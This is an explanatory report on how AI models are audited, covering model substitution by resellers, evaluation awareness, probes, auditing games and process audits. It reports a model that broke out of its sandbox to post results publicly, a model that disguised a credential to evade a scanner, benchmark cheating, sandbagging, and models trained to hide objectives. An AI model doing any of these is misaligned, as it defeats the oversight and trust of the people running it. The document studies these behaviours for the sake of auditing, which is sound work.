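Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested three in depth, across 24 combinations of service and model. Eleven of the combinations failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen prompts with the answers that known models give. One Gemini model scored about 84% on a medical benchmark when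 accessed through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Some resold models gave less harmful answers than the official versions, and others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness.

A researcher who runs a safety test through a reseller may publish a result about a different model from the one named in the paper. Zhang and colleagues note that a fingerprint match is probabilistic and doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive. Their measurements don't cover the other 14 services.

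Several tests for substitution need nothing but text, and a determined provider can defeat most of them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the main ones:

- Asking a model what it is usually reveals its family but not its size, and a provider can use the system prompt to make it give another name.
- A classifier trained on models' writing styles can tell different families apart about 98% of the time, according to earlier work, but it did no better than guessing when Cai and colleagues used it to separate quantised models from the originals.
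- A statistical comparison of two sets of outputs lost its power to detect substitution when the substitute wrote only 20% of the answers.
- Benchmark scores barely differed between most models and their quantised copies, and a provider that recognises benchmark questions can send them to the genuine model.

The log probabilities that a model assigns to each word are a much stronger signal. But many providers don't release them, and the auditor also needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison.

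A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026) from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, needs only text from the provider, though the auditor must still have the genuine model's weights. The auditor runs that model over each returned answer to measure how surprising the answer is. Let s_t be the surprise at the t-th token (a word or part of a word), meaning minus the logarithm of the probability that the genuine model gives it. Let H_t be the surprise one would expect on average at that point, and σ_t² its variance. The score of an answer is

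z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²).

Honest providers run the same model in different ways, for instance by letting it choose unlikely words more often, and this shifts all the scores together. The auditor corrects for this by adjusting the temperature setting until the scores centre on zero. Answers from another model tend to stay surprising after this adjustment. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than an honest set-up would normally produce.

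When the test used 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 services that the researchers classed as honest. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the test essentially never caught it. Auditors can't use this method without the model's weights, which they usually don't have for closed models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking such models through the reasoning summaries that some services already show to users.

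Special hardware can give stronger proof if the provider cooperates. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot tamper with. The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The hardware runs the test and signs a record that ties the result to a hash of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. It later checks the hash again before answering a user, so the user can confirm that the reply came from the audited model.

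The prototype, which ran a small model on ordinary processors, cost 21.7 times as much as running a similar model on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect this to fall to about five times with suitable graphics chips. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of under 3% on such a chip when it served many requests at once, so cost may not be the main obstacle for long. Providers still have to adopt the technology, and everyone has to trust the chip's maker. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require that trust, because they use cryptography to show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends them for on-demand audits, and trusted hardware where the parties are willing to rely on it. With either method, proof about the weights doesn't cover a system prompt or a filter unless the record includes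 those too.

### Models that behave differently under test

An auditor can test the right model in the right configuration and still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Researchers from Apollo Research and the MATS training programme used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets to study whether models can tell tests from real conversations, an ability they called evaluation awareness. Leading models were good at this, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Fortune reported in October 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when evaluators were testing it.

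Evaluation awareness can make a good result hard to interpret. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, when a high score would count against it. It didn't, and answered 99.6% of the questions correctly on one such test. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of those samples the model's reasoning showed at least moderate awareness of an alignment test, compared with none when it had no reason to sandbag. The score therefore doesn't rule out that GPT-5.5 would sandbag if it didn't recognise the test.

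In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with the non-profit lab Transluce on a related ability, which they call user awareness. They gave Claude models information about who the user was, including an email address and a short note on the person's background, and kept the tasks the same. There were 280 identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI
- invented people with the same employers
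- celebrities from outside AI
- invented members of the US public.

For each identity, the models worked through about 100 items in each of four tasks. They predicted their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to requests that might be harmful.

With well-known AI figures, the models' confidence that they would act as they had said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with the general public. Their estimated chance of solving a problem was 1.5 points lower, and their grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. When predicting their own behaviour, they also reasoned before answering 4 points more often. The effects were larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it treated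 borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. In a further test of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence with her than with ordinary users, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount.

A shift of one or two points would rarely change an audit's conclusion. The researchers also chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped some that hadn't, so the averages probably overstate how much identity matters in general. They mainly measured what models say about themselves and how models grade, not how well models do critical work. Still, auditors often use invented people and companies in their tests, and a model could pass such a test and still treat real ones differently in use.

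Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less useful check. In these tests, 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning traces mentioned who the user was, compared with under 3% for the newest Claude and GPT models, even though their behaviour still shifted.

Models can also respond differently in tests because the questions don't resemble what people ask. AISI tested whether 17 text models would disclose that they were AI systems when asked. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their responses, compared with 10–18% for the choice of model. An auditor who uses one style of question could therefore misjudge a model even if it has not detected the test.

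### A score that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR summarizes the results of such tests as a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

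| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating attempts as failures gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for skills it may not have. Leaving the attempts out avoids both problems but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a model this capable. All three figures also depend on METR having caught the cheating, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat.

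How to score cheating depends partly on what the test is meant to show. A company that wants working software gains nothing from a model that looks up the test answers, so cheating should count as failure. But if the test is meant to show whether a model could break into a computer system, finding an unintended route may be the skill that matters.

METR relied instead on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It also found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved less, METR would have to ask whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR believes that ordinary testing before release cannot settle this, because evaluators would need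 deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Failures that appeared only in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had not revealed. It appeared when staff began to use a model built to work unattended for very long periods, the same model that had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry.

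In one case, staff asked the model to improve a method for training small language models and to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the public project's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it ran, was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at this point. This model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results publicly.

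In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past it. OpenAI notes that each step could look acceptable on its own while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. A test that checks one action at a time, or stops after ten minutes, will tend to miss such a sequence.

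OpenAI suspended access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The replay shows that the safeguards work fairly well in situations OpenAI already knew about, but it can't show how they would handle a new kind of failure.

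### Sampling ordinary use

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Krywko reports a disagreement about what auditors should do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behavior when it hasn't detected that it is under scrutiny. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its user-awareness study, replies that sampling random interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems.

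OpenAI's experience supports both of them. Its staff found the failures by watching the model do real work, as Chiodo would expect, but by then it had posted to a public website. Sampling can also miss rare events. In an analysis of internal coding sessions, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of GPT-5.5's responses showed misbehaviour at the second-highest level on OpenAI's severity scale. At that rate, an auditor would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case.

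That analysis used a method that falls between the two positions. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real user conversations with its predecessor, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the last reply. Real requests contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, and no user receives the reply. For coding sessions, OpenAI simulated the responses of outside tools so that the model couldn't affect anything real. When another model had to tell the original session from the simulated one, it was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

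When OpenAI applied the method to the older model, the estimates differed from that model's actual record, sometimes by a lot. An outside auditor would also need the company to share its users' conversations or run the analysis for the auditor. Conversations with an older model probably include few of the jobs that people will give to a newer one that can work for days without supervision.

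## What access to a model's internals and training data adds

A hiring tool may detect an applicant's sex even when it gives the same score to male and female versions of a CV. An auditor who sees only the scores can't tell whether the tool didn't detect the applicant's sex or detected it but didn't use it in that case. Access to the model's internals or training data can help answer questions like this, and each kind of access helps with different questions. In experiments, however, auditors have often done no better with white-box tools than without them.

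### Output probabilities

Output probabilities help an auditor work out how likely a rare answer is. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. An auditor who sees only the finished text has to run the model many times to estimate how often it would give a particular answer. An auditor who sees the probabilities can calculate it. If the answer y consists of the tokens y_1 to y_T, its probability after the prompt x is

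P(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) · p(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1}).

Suppose a dangerous instruction is five tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.1, so the whole instruction has a probability of 1 in 100,000. An auditor would need to sample about 300,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model returns its probabilities for a given text, the auditor can calculate the instruction's probability from a single pass. This is the main reason Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect access to probabilities to make estimates more accurate. The auditor still has to think of the prompt and the answer, and the calculation covers only one wording of an instruction that might have thousands.

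### Reasoning traces

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This trace can help an auditor find out why a model did badly on a test, for instance whether it couldn't do the task or refused to. But some providers release only a summary of it, which can leave out the hesitations and corrections that a reader needs to judge how sure the model was, according to *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

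Even a complete trace may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, and a reader may not be able to use it to spot a problem. Li and colleagues tested whether readers could spot problems by having three OpenAI models judge another model's analyses of security flaws in code. The judges saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, which was all the information they needed. Their verdicts on 59 analyses matched the human labels 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across the work of three models, they rejected only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. They unanimously accepted one claim that null characters inside a string would cause a memory overflow, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character. Two humans who labelled the same analyses agreed moderately well.

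A model's reasoning traces may not reflect the computation behind its answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models often reach correct answers to school mathematics problems through invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems, even though nobody had given them a reason to disguise anything. The same paper cites work in which researchers penalised bad reasoning during training, and the models kept cheating while producing traces that looked harmless. An auditor who relies on traces should therefore ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for how its traces looked during training.

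### Internal activity

A model's internal activity can contain information that appears in neither its answer nor its trace. A common way to look for it is a probe, which is a small classifier. The auditor records the activity of one layer as a list of numbers h, for many inputs where the right label is known, and then fits weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 when a property is present and close to 0 when it is absent. For the hiring tool, the property might be the applicant's sex.

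Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If no classifier could detect from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against flattery than any collection of sample conversations. In practice, a classifier will probably find this information, since a model that has just read a sentence about someone's politics is likely to represent it, but finding it doesn't show that the model uses it.

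An auditor can test whether a signal inside a model affects its output by changing the model's activity and checking whether the output changes. In the security study, probes could detect whether a trace had identified a vulnerability, but so could a classifier that used only the text. Li and colleagues then removed the probe's signal from the model's activity, and the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Removing random signals changed the verdict in between 5 and 11 cases. The difference was borderline statistically significant, so this is modest evidence that the signal affected the answer.

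### Weights, gradients and retraining

An auditor with the weights can calculate gradients and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. Some of these inputs look like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to try. The auditor can also alter the model's internal activity directly to look for a state that produces the failure, without first finding a prompt that leads to it. Casper and colleagues argue that if a model withstands such attacks, auditors can be more confident about its worst-case behavior. A failure is harder to interpret, because perhaps no real prompt would put the model in that state.

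Retraining helps with a different problem, telling whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on this question run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify which were which.

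The auditing team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The probes pointed to a sandbagger, but they also reacted to the distracting habits. With retraining and up to 80 more hours, the team classified two of the five models correctly, up from one.

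Retraining was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example from the test brought both sandbaggers up to full performance. But retraining sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score shows that either way. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for reasons of its own. They had one auditing team and ten models, including those from a practice round, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

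### Training data

Training data can help an auditor trace a behaviour to its source and interpret a test score. If the data contained the answers to a benchmark, a high score may reflect memorisation more than skill. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found previously overlooked hateful and sexual material, including child abuse content, in widely used datasets. An auditor can also look for examples that an outsider planted to corrupt the model, or check whether the developer used copyrighted work.

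Partial information can also be useful. A developer might disclose what share of the data covers topics relevant to both science and weapons-making, and how much of that material probably got past the filters. Charnock and colleagues expect this to help an auditor decide which dangerous abilities to test for. These figures don't show what the model learned from the data, and an auditor would need documents and interviews to find out why the developer chose it.

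### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue against purely black-box audits partly because an auditor can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Such guesses tend to miss jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour), so an audit that finds none doesn't rule them out.

They argue that black-box audits have four other weaknesses. Results depend on who wrote the queries, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor can't study the parts of a system separately, so a refusal might come from the model or from a filter in front of it. Black-box explanations of a decision are often wrong about its cause. Finding failures this way also gives developers little help in fixing them.

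Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits, rejected all five points in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. Instead of guessing at inputs, she uses all the historical data she can get from companies or regulators, which shows how an algorithm treated real people. She thinks an auditor should decide whether something is going wrong, such as a system treating black patients badly, and engineers should find the cause. She also thinks an auditor who was paid for repairs would have an incentive to find problems that can be repaired. O'Neil considers most explanations of algorithms nonsense, and doesn't mind how an algorithm reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

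O'Neil is right about the claims she has in mind. An auditor with a complete record of last year's applicants can measure selection rates directly, and the model's weights would add nothing to the measurement. The rates couldn't be calculated from the weights alone. But her method needs more than public access to the model, because somebody has to hand over the records.

An unreleased model has no records, and a released model's records contain few or no examples of an attack nobody has tried. If a company says its chatbot will never help anyone build a weapon, last year's conversations are weak evidence for that claim. Casper and colleagues worry about this kind of claim and write mostly about rare or hidden behaviour, while O'Neil writes about measured outcomes. Much of the dispute therefore goes away once one specifies what the auditor is supposed to conclude.

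They still disagree about whether an auditor should care why a system passes. Suppose a hiring tool marks applicants down for career gaps, which hurts women, but also favours a degree that more women than men hold. The two effects might cancel out this year, and the tool would pass. If fewer women with that degree apply next year, it may fail. Repeated testing would catch this, as O'Neil would expect, but only after the tool had rejected some applicants. An auditor who understood the cause could have warned the employer earlier.

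Casper and colleagues show that white-box access lets auditors use many more techniques, but this doesn't establish how often auditors find hidden behaviour with them.

### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks gave a model a secret objective and had four teams investigate it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgment. Reward models have flaws, and a language model can learn to exploit them at its users' expense. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks's team trained a model to do this. The team first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that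 include film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to make it exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. One supposed bias was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to such flaws, so concealment was also a way to get higher scores. The team left a few biases out of this later training, which let them check whether the model was pursuing a general objective or repeating habits it had practised.

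Three of the four teams found the objective. The model revealed more about its biases when it wasn't speaking as the assistant, and Marks's team measured two ways to exploit this. The samples revealed something about the biases 1.2% of the time when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 11.4% of the time when it completed a passage describing the assistant in the third person. An auditor could use the second method without seeing any internals.

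Marks's team also ran an interpretability audit with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. Researchers label each feature by reading the text that activates it. This autoencoder was trained on the same synthetic documents as the model, which may have made the objective easier to find.

The replication suggests that these results depend heavily on details of training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained the same objective into a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and both role-switching methods failed almost completely. An off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder had a feature that became active when the model exploited a bias. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and the feature also responded to chemistry and technology. They don't know whether finding it would have helped an auditing team.

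Marks's experiment shows that people can uncover an objective that a model has been trained to hide, but it provides very little evidence about how often they would. Three of the four teams succeeded. If they were a random sample of similar teams, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Auditors also differ in skill, and four teams are too few to separate the effect of a team's access from the effect of who was on it. The experiment also couldn't measure false alarms because it included no harmless models, which Taylor and colleagues later did include.

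Adding more teams is difficult because nobody can replay the game after learning the answer, and there are few experts to recruit. Anthropic therefore gave the same problem to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on an early guess. To get around this, Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, and the rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the objective. But Anthropic had developed the agents on this same problem, so they may do worse on others.

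### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, made a broader comparison using a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours include flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. The researchers implanted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either sample conversations that displayed it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method. Among models that had learned from documents, the stricter method reduced confessions from about half of the test prompts to about 2%.

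The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran each of the 13 set-ups 16 times on every model.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
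| Having the model write the user's messages, with many automatically written prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply, with many automatically written prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three methods, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

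None of the tools that used internal activity matched the best black-box tools. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stricter training, they made the agent slightly worse. On the hardest models, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stricter training, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

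Results varied between behaviours. One model became sceptical of AI regulation when a user asked about specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about regulation, but in 15 with a black-box tool. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. When the agent had that model write user messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

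Several tools did better when the researchers tested them alone than when the agent used them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they suggest some reasons for it:

- The agent often neglected a good tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did.
- Some tools produced false leads. Models altered to be more honest would admit to faults they didn't have.
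- The agent could see good evidence and fail to draw the conclusion. One model cheated at programming by writing code that simply returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features about programming-contest formats, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

AuditBench doesn't show that internal access is worth little, because a more capable agent or a human expert might well use the same tools better. It also doesn't cover access to training data. Its behaviours are artificial, and the narrow training that produced them may leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that develops by accident.

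The successful black-box tools relied on continuing raw text or writing the user's turn, which many commercial services don't let customers do. The usual access labels are a poor guide to such abilities, and researchers apply them differently. Casper and colleagues treat retraining as requiring white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count retraining on the auditor's own data as grey-box. An audit report would be clearer if it listed what the auditor could do.

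### Evidence from the wrong case

Internal evidence can also make an audit report look better supported than it is. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. Yoo kept the passages and instructions the same and varied the accompanying evidence. Some reports drew on notes about the text, and others on internal readings from a second small model that had processed the passage. In one condition, Yoo secretly supplied internal readings from a different passage.

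With the correct internal readings, the reports cited about ten pieces of evidence each, compared with about four with only the notes. Human reviewers rated them almost as accurate (4.60 against 4.68 on a five-point scale) but much less well grounded in the passage (3.25 against 4.52). Reports that had both kinds of evidence scored highest for usefulness but misused evidence more than reports based on the notes alone.

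Even with readings from the wrong passage, the reports cited nearly ten pieces of evidence each. Of these 60 reports, 39 scored at least 4 for both accuracy and misuse of evidence. In those 39, the model had read the passage well enough to reach a sensible conclusion but supported it with irrelevant data. Only 3 of them included a warning that the evidence was weak. Someone who checked only whether the conclusion sounded right would have missed the problem.

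The experiment has a narrow scope. The passage was the main source of truth, so internal readings could add less than they would in a search for hidden behaviour. The report writer was also a small model, and Yoo didn't test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. But auditors could easily apply the method elsewhere. A colleague could swap in another model's readings, and if the auditor's conclusion stayed the same, the original readings weren't supporting it.

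### The costs of deeper access

The information that helps an auditor can also help a thief or a competitor. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that the model's internal activity and gradients may let someone reconstruct some of its weights. Auditors sometimes measure a model's full abilities using a version without refusal training, and a malicious evaluator could use that version to plan a cyberattack.

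Developers can reduce these risks by giving auditors de facto white-box access, in which the model stays on the company's servers. It isn't always obvious what is safe to release. Casper and colleagues point out that releasing a small subset of the weights poses little danger, but the products of weights and internal activity might be enough to reconstruct the model. They also describe a proposal in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and the company runs them on the real one. Auditors could also work on the company's premises, as international nuclear inspectors do. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean rooms", isolated environments for examining sensitive material, and "clean teams", whose members see secrets but stay out of competitive decisions.

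Auditors who work for several AI companies could carry trade secrets from one to another, even by accident. Confidentiality agreements reduce this risk. Casper and colleagues observe that employees may be a bigger risk, since AI companies regularly try to hire one another's researchers.

Deeper access also takes time and skill. Setting up retraining for a large model can take a developer weeks or months, so an auditor who gets the weights without the code may spend most of the audit getting retraining to work. External evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The company also has to find staff to supervise the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with limited information may be enough for a minor update, and that white-box access makes most sense when a model is far more capable than its predecessors or when the decision to release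 it depends on the audit's results.

Even with enough time, an auditor may not know how far to trust the tools. In the sandbagging contest, the auditing team found its probes hard to calibrate and their results hard to explain. AuditBench's tools for reading internal activity needed several stages of filtering before an agent could use them. Before relying on such a tool, an auditor can test it on models with known faults to see how many it misses, and on harmless models to see how many it wrongly flags.

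## Examining how a model was built and approved

A hiring model's weights don't show why the developer chose its training target or who approved its release. To find out, an auditor has to examine the records that the people involved kept and their accounts of what they did.

### An early framework

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out a detailed method for auditing an AI product before launch. Most of the team worked at Google, and they designed the method for the developer's own auditors. They borrowed much of it from aerospace, medical devices and finance.

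| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the product's purpose and who could be harmed | Product requirements, ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who makes which decisions, interview them, and list ways the product could fail | Map of the people involved, interview notes, first failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Check that the expected records exist | Checklist, descriptions of the data and the model |
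| Testing | Try to produce the failures on the list | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on repairs | Repair plan, design history file, summary report |

The design history file comes from medicine. US law requires medical device makers to record design requirements, reviews, tests and changes so that an inspector can later reconstruct how the device was developed. Raji and colleagues wanted AI developers to keep a similar file for each algorithm.

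They tried the method on two invented clients. One wanted a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The mapping stage showed that it would exclude some autistic people and people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less common. The description of the training data showed that about 78% of the people in it were 45 or younger. The auditors could recommend retraining on more varied faces and making the smile trigger optional. The other client wanted a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where a missed case could mean a child's death and a false alarm could break up a family. The company might cancel this project as a result of the audit.

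Because both clients are fictional, the examples illustrate the method but provide no evidence of how often it catches real faults. Raji and colleagues do not specify how close to equal a system's performance across groups must be before a company may release it. They acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine. The audit criteria are also the company's own principles, so an auditor who applies only these has no basis for objecting to the principles.

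### Following a decision to its evidence

Suppose an outside auditor examines the developer of the hiring tool. The auditor first lists the decisions made between setting the tool's purpose and releasing it: which jobs it would cover, what it would predict, which records to train it on, which inputs to allow, what to test and who would approve the result. For each decision, the auditor wants to know who made it, what they knew at the time and which alternatives they rejected.

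The auditor then requests records made while the model was being built and approved, including design documents, minutes, training settings and the results of failed tests. It helps to get some of these directly from the systems that generate them automatically, because staff assembling a folder for the audit may leave out something awkward. Records are often missing. Verma and colleagues report that many developers regard documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry, and that details about data from outside suppliers are especially poor.

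If a document is missing, Raji and colleagues' method lets the auditor write it afterwards or ask the product team to do so. This can help the company with its next product, but it is poor evidence about the last one, because a document written months after a decision records what people remember, or what they wish they had considered.

Interviews fill some of the gaps. Raji and colleagues recommend semi-structured interviews with people close to the development work, and they warn that yes-or-no questions can turn a checklist into a box-ticking exercise. "How did you decide what the tool should predict?" is a better question than "Did you consider bias?" Separate interviews can also reveal decisions that made sense to each team but not together. For example, the data team might exclude past employees who had no performance rating. Another team might later choose performance ratings as the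 training target, unaware that most of those excluded were women who had worked part-time.

Next, the auditor traces a sample of decisions to evidence. Looking for the approval of each version in the release log would reveal a version that went out without one, which the auditor would never find by starting from the file of approvals. For each version, the auditor can check whether the test report predates the approval and concerns the same version, and whether the approver saw any bad results. The auditor can also check that the training code used the target named in the design document.

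Finally, the auditor compares practice with policy. If the developer's policy requires a bias test before every release, and 4 of 20 sampled releases had none, the staff broke the policy. But staff can also follow a bad policy, so to criticise the policy itself, the auditor needs another criterion, such as a law or a published standard.

A process audit can reveal an illegal method behind an acceptable result. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an employer whose algorithm favours some groups and who then adjusts the scores until the groups look balanced. An audit of selection rates would find nothing wrong, but the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits changing scores on the basis of protected characteristics. A matched-pair test might also miss the adjustment if the employer makes it after the tool has scored the applications. An auditor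 who reads the code or asks how the employer produced the final scores is much more likely to find it.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known example of a faulty training target comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care.

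The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. At the hospital the researchers studied, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Doctors considered whether to enrol their other patients above the 55th percentile. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. To estimate the effect on access, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

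The algorithm did not use race as an input, so an auditor who submitted two identical patient records with different races would have got identical scores. The fault was that the developer had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, for example, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of barriers to getting care and differences in how the health system treated them. The scores therefore understated Black patients' need for care relative to White patients'.

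Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three algorithms of their own on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The algorithm trained to predict chronic conditions was somewhat worse at identifying the patients who would spend the most. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the algorithm trained to predict cost.

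These findings required different kinds of evidence.

| Finding | What the researchers needed |
|---|---|
| Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score | Scores, race and health records |
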